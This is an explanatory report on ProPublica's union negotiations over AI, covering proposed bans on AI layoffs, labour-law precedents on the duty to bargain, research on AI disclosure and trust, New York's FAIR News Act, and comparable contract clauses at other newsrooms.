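In a hypothetical newsroom, eight production editors copy-edit stories, write headlines and prepare pages for publication. Each earns $90,000 a year. In January the newsroom adopts an AI editing tool. By June donations are well below budget, and in July managers cut four of the editors' jobs, saving $360,000 a year in salaries. The managers blame the shortfall in donations, but the union says they chose production jobs because the tool could do half of the editors' work.

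If the contract puts no limits on layoffs, managers can cut all four jobs, whatever the cause, and choose who leaves. They might keep the editors who are quickest with the new tool and lay off someone with 15 years' service. The union could ask to negotiate over severance, but it would have no contract violation to take to an arbitrator.

**A ban on AI layoffs.** The result depends on the contract's wording and the evidence. Suppose the managers' planning documents show that, without the tool, they would have cut one production editor and three jobs in other departments. If the contract bans only layoffs caused solely by AI, the union loses, because donations also fell. If it bans layoffs that would not have happened without AI, three of the four layoffs break the contract. If it bans any layoff to which AI contributed, the union has a good case for all four.

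Suppose the arbitrator applies the but-for test and rules nine months after the layoffs. Three production editors return to work, and if they have earned nothing in the meantime, each is owed $67,500, for a total of $202,500. The ban has saved their jobs, but the newsroom is still short of money and could now lay off three people in other departments, as it would have done without the tool.

Without the planning documents, the union might not be able to prove any of this. Managers could point to the fall in donations, and the union would have little evidence besides the timing of the tool's arrival.

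Suppose the contract instead gives enhanced severance of 12 extra weeks' pay to anyone laid off because of AI. At a salary of $90,000, that is about $20,800 a person, or $83,100 for all four. The newsroom still saves about $276,900 in salaries in the first year, before ordinary severance, and the full $360,000 in each later year. The payment gives the editors about three more months to find work, but it is unlikely to change the newsroom's decision. Managers might even find it cheaper to pay than to dispute the cause of the layoffs. If they do dispute it and an arbitrator accepts that donations were to blame, the editors get no extra money.

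**Seniority and recall.** Finally, suppose the contract requires the newsroom to lay off its newest production editors first and put them on a recall list for 14 months, the period in ProPublica's 2026 contract. Nobody has to prove what caused the layoffs. The newsroom still cuts all four jobs, but the editor with 15 years' service stays if at least four colleagues joined later, and someone hired the previous year is laid off instead.

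How much the recall list helps depends on why the jobs disappeared. If donations recover the next spring and the newsroom reopens two of the jobs, two of the laid-off editors can return. But if the tool has permanently taken over the work, there may be no production jobs to reopen, and the list will help only if the editors can use their priority to get other newsroom jobs.

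## Why did management refuse a ban, and why did the union insist?

Management refused to ban AI layoffs mainly because nobody knew what AI would be able to do by the end of a multiyear contract, and it wanted to be free to decide later. Much the same uncertainty led the union to insist on a ban, because staff wanted a guarantee in case AI threatened their jobs.

### Can a contract keep up with AI?

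Tyson Evans, speaking for management, told CJR it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". He thought ProPublica and other organizations were therefore right to hesitate over multiyear commitments. Recent history supports him. A four-year newsroom contract signed in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, would have been binding until July 2026, yet its negotiators could hardly have written sensible rules for tools they had never seen.

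Some union officials also find it hard to write contract terms for AI. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents staff at The Associated Press, told the Reuters Institute that AI was "a moving target" because the technology changes just when a clause seems settled. But he was talking mainly about how newsrooms use AI, and he thought it was harder to agree on which uses to allow than on cuts to the workforce.

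A rule about which AI tools may suggest headlines could be out of date within months. A ban on AI layoffs needs fewer predictions about software because it restricts what ProPublica does to its staff, although its definition of AI could still become outdated. *How Media Unions Stabilize Technological Hype* (Ananny and Karr, 2025) quotes Justin Murphy, a Rochester reporter who wanted this kind of promise. He accepted that the company might use AI in any way as the technology developed, provided it did not replace journalists or their work.

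Unions have also bargained over new technology for decades. *Negotiating Technological Change* (Salamon, 2024) gives the example of the Oshawa Times in Canada, where union members struck in 1966 and won job-security protections. Management could reply that earlier machines usually did one task that both sides could describe in advance, whereas nobody can list everything AI may do by 2030.

Evans also told Bauder that contract terms would "freeze editorial decisions" for years. This is a good argument against some of the Guild's other demands. ProPublica's policy, for example, rules out using AI to generate or manipulate photos, video and audio, according to TheWrap. If the contract contained that rule and ProPublica later wanted a synthetic voice to read articles aloud, it would need the union's consent. Managers at The New York Times took a similar position in their own talks. The paper's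 editorial principles already require human guidance and review of generative AI, but CJR reported that managers were reluctant to put the requirement in a contract.

A ban on layoffs would leave editors free to choose their tools but could limit how they use any money those tools save. Suppose software took over most of the copy-editing and ProPublica wanted to spend the savings on more investigative reporters. Under a ban, it would have to retrain the copy editors, wait for them to leave or find the money elsewhere. ProPublica said it was exploring how AI could make more room for investigative work, and a ban would rule out one way of doing that. This is probably management's best reason for calling the ban a promise it could not responsibly keep.

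### Does uncertainty favor flexibility or insurance?

ProPublica had never had layoffs, and Evans called AI-related ones an "unlikely event". If Evans was right, staff would probably never need the clause. But with the clause, ProPublica would risk a legal dispute whenever it cut jobs for another reason, because the union could claim that AI was the real cause.

The same record can support the union's case. An employer gives up little by promising not to do something it never planned to do. Mark Olalde, the reporter on the bargaining committee, told Poynter that the union wanted a system in place in case of layoffs. The two sides can agree on such a system more easily while nobody's job is in immediate danger.

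Management said both that AI layoffs were unlikely and that it was too soon to know what AI would do. These statements are compatible if management thought the risk was small but could not rule out a bad outcome. But people usually insure against this kind of risk. Homeowners buy fire insurance because a fire would ruin them, even though most houses never burn down.

Flexibility is valuable to an employer facing an uncertain future because it lets the employer wait before deciding, but it also leaves the risk with the staff. A copy editor has one salary to lose, and if AI makes copy editors unnecessary at ProPublica, it will probably do so at other newsrooms too, making another job hard to find. ProPublica can spread the risk more easily because it has several departments to move people into, holds reserves worth more than a year's spending, and decides when to introduce a tool.

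The cost of a ban would depend on how many jobs AI made unnecessary. In the likely case, which might be ten jobs at $120,000 a year each in pay and benefits, keeping those people would cost roughly $1.2 million a year, or about 2% of what ProPublica spent in 2025. It could afford that for the length of a contract. In the case that staff fear most, which might be 50 jobs, the bill would be $6 million a year, or about 12% of spending, and donors might reasonably ask why they were paying it.

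Management accepted that staff should have some insurance when it offered enhanced severance. The employer can calculate the cost of severance in advance, while the cost of a ban depends on how many jobs AI could replace. That uncertainty is a good reason to limit a ban but a weaker reason to refuse one altogether, especially for an organization that was growing and had ample reserves.

### Would a temporary or adjustable ban have worked?

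A shorter contract would have been the simplest way to limit a ban, but it would have suited ProPublica badly because the two sides needed about 31 months to bargain their first one. With a two-year contract, they might have been bargaining again after 18 months, over pay and discipline as well as AI. The ban might also still have applied after the contract expired, because contract terms generally stay in force while the sides negotiate new ones.

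A reopening clause is more precise. It lets either side renegotiate the AI terms while the rest of the contract stays fixed. ProPublica could have agreed to a ban in July 2026 with a right to reopen it in January 2028. The two sides would also have to agree on what happens if those talks fail. Management gains little if the ban continues until both sides agree to change it, but if the ban lapses, management can refuse to agree and wait for it to end. Sending the dispute to an arbitrator would avoid both problems, but an outsider would decide a question that matters a great deal to both sides.

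The Guild and other nonprofit newsroom unions had already asked in their joint demands to bargain over AI between contracts, The Objective reported. Ananny and Karr found that this was among the proposals unions raised most often. If ProPublica's management refused to bargain this way, as Olalde said, it must have objected to more than the length of the contract. It also wanted to make decisions about AI without negotiating each one. That is a reasonable concern if every new transcription tool could set off weeks of talks, though a clause could limit bargaining to tools that affect jobs.

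A sunset date would end the ban automatically, say after two years of a four-year contract. Management would know when its obligation ended, and staff would be protected until then. But AI will probably be more capable in 2029 than in 2027, so the protection would end when staff were more likely to need it. Managers could also postpone a planned layoff until the week after the ban expired. The union could reduce that problem by making enhanced severance apply from the sunset date.

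ABC News's three-year contract combines a fixed promise with regular discussion. It bans laying off current employees because of generative AI and requires advance notice of new AI systems, negotiation over their effects and two meetings a year, according to CJR. The four-year contract at VTDigger, a Vermont news site, requires 60 days' notice and bargaining over effects, according to the newsletter Progressives for AI. A reopening clause or a structure like ABC's would have addressed most of what ProPublica said publicly about changing technology, but neither would have helped if management simply wanted to keep the right to replace jobs with AI.

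### Why did the union also want a say?

Agnel Philip, a data reporter who chaired the ProPublica Guild, told CJR that management had so far been conservative with AI, but he wanted "a seat at that table" while newsrooms were still working out how to use it. The union could make its case without showing that ProPublica had already misused AI, because careful managers can leave, or change their minds and rewrite a policy when donations fall. Olalde called the existing guidelines "a little bit squishy" in an interview with Sato, and told Poynter that ProPublica's AI policy had a "glaring hole" because it did not cover job protection or staff input.

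Staff also know things about AI tools that executives may not. A reporter who checks how an AI system sorted thousands of records learns how often it makes mistakes, while the manager who bought it may have seen only a demonstration. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, argued that requiring a journalist's involvement would prevent errors. Management can get much of this benefit by asking staff for advice, without a duty to bargain. But managers can ignore inconvenient advice, and the Guild wanted more influence than that.

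Schleuss had a harsher explanation for why AI terms were becoming harder to win, telling Bauder that "the greedy side of the organization" was running too many newsrooms. This fits ProPublica poorly, because it has no owners who could pocket the savings. But Olalde said ProPublica's positions on AI and job protection closely resembled those of for-profit chains such as USA Today Co. A nonprofit can also want to cut its payroll, because donations have fallen or because it would rather spend the money on something else.

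Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, said AI in journalism "can't be the Wild West" and that ProPublica's size meant it set a standard for investigative reporting, according to The Spokesman-Review. She noted that CalMatters, a nonprofit news site in California, had agreed not to replace any employee's position with AI. ProPublica's communications director, Alexis Stephens, told Sato that the company's proposals on the remaining issues matched what other NewsGuild units had accepted. Both could be right, since NewsGuild contracts differ and each side could cite the ones that suited it.

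The union had a reason to insist on a ban even if the risk of AI layoffs at ProPublica was low, because the contract could set a precedent. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, warned in CJR that contracts giving staff no say over AI could quickly become the standard. Management might have seen the same argument as a request that ProPublica take on a long-term obligation to help the union elsewhere.

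The Guild's arguments were common among American media unions. Mike Ananny, who studies communication at the University of Southern California, and Jake Karr, of New York University's law school, collected 49 texts dating from April 2022 to July 2024: 12 press articles, 23 union statements and 14 contracts or excerpts from contracts. They separately labeled passages using a shared list of 58 codes for problems, roles and solutions, then settled their differences. The automation of journalists' work appeared in the most texts and came up most often.

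Ananny and Karr grouped their findings into six themes, most of which also came up at ProPublica. Unions complained that publishers controlled the pace of AI, and wanted publishers and staff to write the rules together. They said secrecy had damaged trust, that journalists should decide whether a tool met their standards, and that unreliable software should not replace them. They wanted control over how companies used their work, names and likenesses. They thought bargaining was necessary but not enough without public pressure and new laws. Unions in the study often accused publishers of rushing into AI, but at ProPublica, Philip described a cautious employer and still wanted a contract.

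*News Unions Are Grappling with Generative AI*, by Ananny and Karr, shows what unions said in public and what some of them won in contracts, but not whether their fears were justified or whether the clauses work. Ananny and Karr chose the texts by searching union and trade-press sites, and covered only US unions. They made no quantitative claims from their counts and call the patterns "a snapshot in time". They do not list ProPublica's union among those whose statements or contracts they collected, and their material ends 20 months before the union's strike vote.

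They also noted three subjects that unions rarely raised: AI's environmental costs, the workers who prepare its training data, and its effect on journalists' job satisfaction and stress. The last matters for any ban on layoffs because someone can keep a job but lose the work that made it worthwhile. Katie Campbell, a Guild member, raised a related concern when she told Sato that some colleagues were struggling with the idea of AI taking over core functions that people do better.

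### Do binding AI rules reassure readers and donors?

Schleuss also argued that guaranteeing a journalist's involvement would help a newsroom build trust with its readers. This would matter a lot to ProPublica, which depends on donations. Research by Benjamin Toff, who directs the Minnesota Journalism Center, only partly supports the claim.

In March 2025, Toff and Poynter surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,128 American adults for Poynter/University of Minnesota's *2025 Survey on Americans’ Attitudes about Journalism and AI* (2025). When AI writes the text of news stories, 52% considered disclosure "very important" and another 20% "somewhat important", even if journalists had checked the facts. The margin of error was about four points, so the "very important" group may be slightly under half. In the same survey, 58% wanted newsrooms to use AI only after setting clear ethical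 guidelines, 20% wanted no AI in news at all, and 2% favored experimenting even if it led to mistakes. Among people who knew the most about how news works, a group that probably includes many ProPublica readers, 76% wanted guidelines first.

*As newsrooms look to innovate with AI, Americans remain skeptical and distrusting* (Toff, 2025) concluded that most people would accept some AI if it came with guidelines and transparency. But people who want disclosure do not necessarily trust a story more when they get it. *Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2024), an experiment with AI-generated articles, found that Americans trusted articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, though they did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted news more and knew more about journalism. Listing the sources used to generate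 an article largely offset it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) cites four other studies that found a similar loss of trust.

Toff then worked with Trusting News, an organization that helps newsrooms earn trust, and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms put AI labels on real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. According to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, 42% of respondents said the label made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. WVXU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the other 28% said it made no difference. In this survey, 30% wanted newsrooms never to use AI, compared with 20% in the national sample. The respondents did not represent the public, because they chose whether to take part, 92% were white and 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. People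 with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer.

Two experiments were a better test, because they compared people who saw a label with people who read the same story without one. The first had 3,995 participants and used invented stories from a fictional news outlet. Labels saying that AI had helped transcribe interviews or analyze documents caused a small but statistically significant drop in trust. This is awkward for ProPublica, whose reporters have used AI to sort through large amounts of material. Confidence was higher when the label explained how and why the newsroom had used AI and said that a human had reviewed the work. The second experiment had 2,008 participants and used real articles from Swiss Info and USA Today. Labels on AI summaries or translations caused no significant loss of trust.

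Labels in the second experiment linked to the newsroom's AI policy, and Trusting News suggested that such links might help. The experiment cannot establish this, because it also involved different uses of AI and well-known news brands. None of the studies tested the Guild's demand for contract rules that staff could enforce. Few readers would know whether a promise came from a policy or a contract, but those who did might reasonably find the contract more believable, since management could not quietly drop it.

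The research also doesn't help much in choosing between the two sides on disclosure, because both favored it. ProPublica would face any loss of trust with or without a contract clause. A ban on AI layoffs might be more popular, since Trusting News found that engaged readers worried about journalists losing their jobs to AI. Toff's studies did not measure whether such a ban would increase trust in a newsroom or donations to it. The foundations that support ProPublica might value job protection, or they might prefer that it spend any savings from AI on more reporting.

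## Did ProPublica have to bargain before adopting an AI policy?

ProPublica probably had to bargain over the penalties attached to the AI rules it published in March 2026, but it may have been free to write the rules without bargaining. Employers must bargain over working conditions, but judges have given publishers more freedom than most employers to set standards for what they publish. The union took the matter to the NLRB in April, and the case was still open three weeks before the staff ratified their contract.

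### What the policy covers

ProPublica published five principles for using AI: accountability, verification, transparency, integrity and privacy. Staff must review any AI-assisted work and hold it to the usual editorial standards. They must treat AI output as unverified source material, because the tools can make things up or reflect bias. ProPublica promises to tell readers when AI plays "a meaningful role" in the reporting of a story. It will not use AI to generate or alter images, audio or video in ways that could mislead the audience. Staff may put confidential information only into secure, trusted systems.

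The rule on images, audio and video is narrower than the complete ban TheWrap reported. It would probably allow a clearly labeled synthetic voice to read articles aloud.

The closest the policy comes to protecting jobs is a sentence stating that AI tools "do not replace the original reporting, analysis and judgment of our journalists". This limits how ProPublica may use AI in its stories, but it doesn't set a minimum number of journalists. ProPublica could dismiss half its copy editors and have the rest review AI edits without breaking any of the five principles. The policy contains nothing about layoffs, retraining or pay, and it gives staff no role in choosing tools or revising the rules, which ProPublica expects to do as the technology changes.

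Managers can discipline or fire staff for any breach of these rules. A shorter version of the principles appears in ProPublica's *Code of Ethics*, which all employees must read every year and confirm in writing that they have read. A reporter could be disciplined or fired, for example, for pasting a whistleblower's memo into a public chatbot. The code gives no date for its AI passage, so it is unclear whether staff already faced this risk before March.

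### Two accounts of the consultation

Management told Poynter that it had sent the principles to the union's bargaining committee before publishing them and that "they offered no meaningful edits". Mark Olalde, the reporter on that committee, said the union was never able to change or bargain over the policy.

Both accounts could be accurate, because an employer can ask for comments on a draft without being willing to negotiate. The committee also had little reason to edit principles that the union already supported.

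Neither side has said publicly how long the committee had to respond or whether it asked for talks. Those details could matter because a union that gets proper notice of a change and does not ask to bargain can lose its legal right to object, unless the employer had already made up its mind.

### The duty to bargain

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, an employer commits an unfair labor practice if it refuses to bargain with its employees' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. Either side may raise other lawful topics, such as the design of the website, but the other side does not have to discuss them. The Guild's proposed ban on AI layoffs was almost certainly a mandatory subject because it concerned job security, so management had to discuss it but did not have to agree to it.

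The rule that an employer must bargain before changing working conditions comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Katz* (1962). A steel products company had changed its sick leave and given raises on its own during talks with a union. The Court held that such a change breaks the law even if the employer otherwise bargains in good faith, because it removes a subject from negotiation while the union is still trying to bargain over it.

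An employer can normally act on its own once bargaining reaches an impasse. But during talks for a whole contract, the Board requires an impasse over the contract as a whole under *Bottom Line Enterprises* (1991), except in economic emergencies or when the union stalls. In March 2026, ProPublica and the Guild were still negotiating, and management said it wanted a deal. Sending the committee a draft would therefore have been a weak defense if the AI policy was a mandatory subject.

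The change must also be significant. Management could argue that its reporters already had to check facts and protect sources, so the principles only applied those duties to AI. ProPublica described the principles as the guardrails "underlying our practices".

### Is an editorial policy a working condition?

News organizations have no general exemption from labor law. In 1937 the Supreme Court rejected The Associated Press's argument that the First Amendment protected its decision to fire an editorial employee for union activity. But judges have been wary of applying labor law to decisions about what to publish.

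The closest precedent involves the Pottstown Mercury, a Pennsylvania newspaper whose publisher imposed an ethics code without bargaining. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that protecting a paper's editorial integrity is at the core of a publisher's control, and sent the case back to the National Labor Relations Board. In *Peerless Publications* (1987), the Board presumed that rules affecting working conditions are mandatory subjects of bargaining. A publisher can overcome that presumption by showing that a rule protects the core purpose of the business, is narrow and clear, and applies only to the employees it needs to cover. The Board found the Mercury's rules too broad.

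ProPublica's principles would do better than most on the first point. A news organization that publishes invented facts or exposes its sources has failed at its main job, and the code's AI passage covers only newsroom use. The union could reply that some wording is vague. A reporter who used AI to search 10,000 documents and then found the crucial one by hand might not know whether AI had played "a meaningful role".

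The union's best argument concerns discipline. In a 1976 case about The Capital Times, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, the Board treated the penalties in an ethics code as a mandatory subject of bargaining, even though the paper could write the ethical rule on its own. By that reasoning, ProPublica could decide alone that reporters must verify AI output, but would have to bargain over whether a first mistake should lead to a warning or a dismissal.

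Later courts might give publishers even more freedom. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the Board's rulings against the Santa Barbara News-Press, largely because the employees' campaign had sought control over the paper's content. The Guild's demand for a say over AI involves both working conditions, such as a rule against disciplining someone who refuses a faulty tool, and issues closer to editorial control, such as a rule on which stories may use AI.

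Even if the Board had ruled entirely in the Guild's favor, the Guild would have gained little protection from layoffs. The Board typically orders an employer to bargain and, if the union asks, to withdraw the unlawful change. Withdrawing principles that the Guild agreed with would not have helped anyone. The Board also could not have added job protections to the policy, because the policy did not address jobs and so had not changed anyone's job.

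### Would ProPublica have to bargain before an AI layoff?

The law is unsettled on whether an employer must bargain over a decision to replace staff with software, as opposed to its consequences. Two Supreme Court cases support different answers.

In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer hired a contractor to maintain its plant more cheaply and dismissed the union members who did that work. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first, because the same work continued in the same plant, the company had made no new investment, and the union could have offered to reduce labor costs. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote in a separate opinion that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labor-saving machinery.

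In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company stopped serving a nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Supreme Court weighed the benefits of bargaining against the burden on the business, and held that the company did not have to bargain over its decision to leave but did have to bargain over the effects, such as severance. In a footnote, the Court declined to express a view on several other kinds of decision, including automation.

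*Fibreboard* would probably require ProPublica to bargain before sending its copy-editing to an outside firm to save money, whether or not the firm used AI. If ProPublica closed a regional office because a grant had ended, *First National Maintenance* would probably leave the decision to management.

Replacing copy editors with software falls between these cases. The union would say that ProPublica was publishing the same kind of journalism and only trying to spend less on salaries, which staff could help it do by accepting shorter hours or different work. It could also cite *Lapeer Foundry* (1988), in which the Board held that employers must bargain over decisions to lay people off for economic reasons. Management would call the software a modern form of Stewart's labor-saving machinery. The union's argument seems better when an employer buys an inexpensive subscription and cuts a few jobs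 to save money, and management's seems better when the layoffs result from a large investment in a new way of working.

Whichever side won, ProPublica would have to bargain over the effects, which include severance, retraining, transfers and the order of layoffs. An employer that skips those talks often has to give each laid-off person at least two weeks' pay. But a duty to bargain can only delay a layoff, because ProPublica could go ahead if the talks reached a genuine impasse. That is why a union would want a ban in its contract.

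The duty to bargain also entitles a union to relevant information. Learning early what software a company plans to buy may give the union time to negotiate before managers commit to the purchase. In *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action*, The NewsGuild of New York accused The New York Times of ignoring three requests, beginning on March 26, 2026, for information about its past, current and planned use of AI and the effects on employees.

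### Why the union called the walkout an unfair labor practice strike

The label affects whether strikers can lose their jobs to permanent replacements. Lawyers call a strike over pay or other contract terms an economic strike. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been allowed to fill economic strikers' jobs permanently. Employers may not fire them for striking and must generally offer them suitable jobs that open up later, but a striker could wait a long time for one.

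If an employer's unfair labor practice helped cause the strike, the strikers can return to their jobs as soon as they offer to do so unconditionally, even if the employer must dismiss their replacements. The employer may still hire temporary staff during the strike.

An unlawful practice does not have to be the only cause of an unfair labor practice strike. That rule helped the Guild, because its members were clearly also striking over the contract. On the day of the strike, the NewsGuild of New York put management's refusal to agree to contract terms in the headline of its statement and mentioned the charge near the end. Members had also authorized the strike more than two weeks before the union filed the charge. Management could have used both facts to argue that the staff would have walked out anyway. The CWA still called it an "unfair labor practice strike" after the contract was ratified.

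A union cannot make a strike an unfair labor practice strike just by calling it one. If the NLRB had decided that ProPublica was free to adopt the policy, the strikers would have had only the weaker protection of economic strikers, who can be permanently replaced. That risk was small for a one-day strike, since ProPublica could hardly have hired permanent replacements for investigative reporters in 24 hours. It would have grown if the union had used the other four strike days its members had authorized. The Board has also sometimes denied protection to workers who stage a series of short strikes for the same goal, so a separate legal grievance could have helped the union defend another walkout.

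Congress could remove most of this uncertainty. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommended the PRO Act, a long-stalled labor bill, as a way to help unions bargain over AI. The bill would bar employers from permanently replacing workers in economic strikes too.

### What became of the charge

The union filed the charge with the NLRB's Manhattan office on April 6. The case record, NLRB's *Pro Publica* (2026), lists one allegation, in a category that covers both unilateral changes and breaches of contract. On July 9 the case was open, and its docket contained only the charge. Members ratified the contract 22 days later.

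The union may well have dropped the AI charge, since unions commonly drop charges when they settle a contract and an earlier charge against ProPublica was withdrawn soon after ratification. The union filed that charge in December 2023, the month bargaining began, accusing ProPublica of having "coercive rules", which are workplace rules that could discourage employees from exercising their right to organize. According to NLRB's *ProPublica, Inc* (2023), the agency approved a request to withdraw it on August 11, 2026, eleven days after ratification.

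Individuals, rather than the union, also filed two charges against ProPublica in 2025. Both alleged unlawful discipline and unilateral changes, and neither listed AI as an issue. The one filed in November, recorded in NLRB's *Pro Publica, Inc* (2025), also alleged a violation of the right to have a union representative at an interview that could lead to discipline. The Guild wanted to secure that right in its contract.

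The union could not have expected a quick ruling on the AI policy. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, explains that staff at a regional office first investigate a charge. If they find merit, the office should issue a complaint, which starts formal proceedings. Otherwise, the union can withdraw the charge or have it dismissed. A case that goes ahead normally has a hearing before a judge, then a decision by the Board in Washington and possibly an appeal in federal court. The union withdrew the 2023 charge after it had been pending for almost 32 months.

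The agency was also short of staff. Boyle (2026), in *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints*, wrote a week after the strike that its leaders knew this but were making complaints harder to file instead of asking for more staff. OnLabor's *News & Commentary* (2026), a digest on a labor law blog, reported that month that a new case-docketing system was leading to dismissals.

The Board needs three of its five members to decide cases. It lacked that quorum for most of 2025, after President Trump removed one member, and regained it that December. Trump nominated a third Republican in April 2026. The only Democrat's term ended on August 27, so the Board could decide cases after that only if the Senate had confirmed a new member. Regional offices can investigate charges without a Board quorum, but they cannot issue the Board's final rulings.

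### New York's bill on AI in the news

For a time, New York lawmakers considered a wider ban on AI job losses than the one the Guild wanted. Senator Patricia Fahy filed the bill, New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), in July 2025. Its original text would have barred news employers from using generative AI in ways that resulted in anyone's dismissal or displacement, or in a cut to hours, wages or benefits. It would also have barred uses that led to a "transfer of existing duties" from workers. Taken literally, that would have stopped a newsroom from giving software a task that a copy editor had been doing, even if the copy editor kept the job.

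The original bill would also have required employers to tell staff how they used AI, have a person review AI-made content before publication, and get journalists' consent before training AI on their work. Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic announced it in February 2026 with support from the NewsGuild of New York and other unions. Their announcement, *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (New York State Senate, 2026), described the rules on disclosure and human review but did not mention the ban on job losses.

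Lawmakers then removed every job provision. In the amended text published by the New York State Senate, they still declared a strong interest in preserving "human news work", but the only duty they kept was to label content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. Content eligible for copyright would be exempt. ProPublica's own disclosure rule is broader in one respect, since it covers a story that a reporter wrote without AI if AI played a meaningful part in the research.

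The Senate passed the final version on June 4, 2026, and the Assembly the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025). The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reported votes of 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly. The state attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, and could ask a court to stop publication, according to R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), which opposes the bill.

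The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reports that Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, supported even this reduced version because newsrooms can currently change their AI guidelines "at will". Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that the state would force publishers to take a position on a public controversy, and that officials could use the power to stop publication for political censorship. He preferred to protect unions' ability to bargain over AI. That would avoid the constitutional problem because publishers would be agreeing to the rules, but it would not help newsrooms without a union.

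Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to sign or veto the bill, and had not acted by October 1. On November 20 she vetoed a different bill, also passed almost unanimously, that would have made AI companies warn users that their systems' answers might be wrong. According to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), she objected to its "one-size-fits-all approach" and thought it might violate free-speech protections, much the same complaint that publishers have made about the news bill.

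## Have other newsrooms agreed to such bans, and can they be enforced?

At least six media companies had agreed in union contracts to ban AI job losses by the time ProPublica's staff voted in March 2026. New York lawmakers proposed a ban of their own but dropped it. No arbitrator seems to have ruled on any of the contract bans. The closest evidence on enforcement comes from a case at Politico over a different kind of AI clause and from a job guarantee that newspaper printers won in 1974.

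### What the bans cover

The full wording of two of the bans is public. CWA has published the Ziff Davis ban. The Writers Guild of America East, which represents news writers as well as screenwriters, has published the ABC News ban in its contract, the *WGA-ABC National Agreement 2025-2028* (2025).

For the others, outsiders mostly have to rely on summaries. Digiday's *Gannett’s new contract language around AI unsettles local union* quoted a description of the contract at Future, a British publisher of magazines and websites. In The Hollywood Reporter, Kilkenny (2025) reported the terms at New York magazine. NewsGuild summarized two more of its deals in *New Republic Union secures three-year deal with $21k increase in salary floor* and *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*. The Associated Press (AP) may also belong on the list because its union's agreement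 implicitly bars the company from using AI to displace staff, according to the Reuters Institute.

| Employer and date | Who has the protection | What the employer may not do | Limits and exceptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future, December 2023 | Union members | Make "layoffs due to AI" | None stated | Digiday |
| AP, December 2023 | Staff in the News Media Guild | Use AI to displace a staff member | The ban is implicit | Reuters Institute |
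| Ziff Davis, July 2024 | Everyone in the bargaining unit | Lay off staff as a result of generative AI, or use it to cut base salaries | Existing aids such as spell-check do not count as generative AI | CWA |
| ABC News, January 2025 | Staff employed on February 1, 2025 | Lay off staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI to produce news for broadcast | Leaves out later hires and temporary staff; applies during the 2025–2028 contract | WGA East |
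| New York magazine, February 2025 | Union members | Lay off staff "solely because of AI" | If AI is a partial cause, the company may lay off staff but owes four extra weeks' severance | Kilkenny |
| The New Republic, by early 2026 | Editorial and publishing staff in the union | Use AI for layoffs, pay cuts or filling vacant union jobs | Staff may use AI as a "complementary tool" | NewsGuild |
| CalMatters, by March 2026 | The whole unit, newsroom and business side | Replace any employee's position with AI | Layoffs for other reasons | NewsGuild |

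Summaries can make a ban sound broader than it is. In a January 2025 announcement about AI terms, WGA East (2025) wrote that ABC News had agreed not to lay off any current staff employees. But the contract forbids only layoffs that result directly from using generative AI "to generate news material for broadcast". If ABC used AI to transcribe interviews and then laid off the people who did that work, the ban probably would not apply, because the contract lists transcription and research separately from writing the news.

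The ABC ban also applies only "during the term" of the contract. ABC could therefore argue that the ban ends when the contract expires, even if other terms stay in force during the next round of bargaining.

Temporary employees at ABC get much less. If AI-written news eliminates the shifts of someone who worked at least 170 days in the previous year, the company owes that person three weeks' notice or the equivalent pay. The union cannot take the decision to arbitration. ABC must also pay four days' wages for each consecutive year in which the employee worked at least 170 days, and it may offer to double that sum if the employee gives up any legal claims. A temporary news writer with five such years would receive 20 days' pay, or 40 if ABC made that offer and the writer accepted.

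In return, ABC kept broad rights over the technology. It may require employees to use generative AI in preparing news copy, and employees need its consent to use AI on their own initiative. In the contract, the two sides state that they are "unable to forecast" how AI will affect working conditions. ProPublica's management cited the same uncertainty to justify refusing guarantees. ABC handled the uncertainty by protecting a fixed group of people from one kind of layoff for three years.

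New York magazine's ban is the weakest of the six because the word "solely" means it doesn't apply when a layoff has any other genuine cause. The extra severance partly makes up for this. For an editor earning $90,000, four weeks' pay is about $6,900.

The New Republic's terms are the strictest because they limit the use of AI in editorial work as well as layoffs. According to the NewsGuild, staff may use generative AI to help with editorial work but not as "a primary tool" for creating it. The magazine therefore could not have software draft its articles even if every writer kept a job. ProPublica's management complained about frozen editorial decisions, and that complaint fits a rule like this much better than it fits a ban on layoffs.

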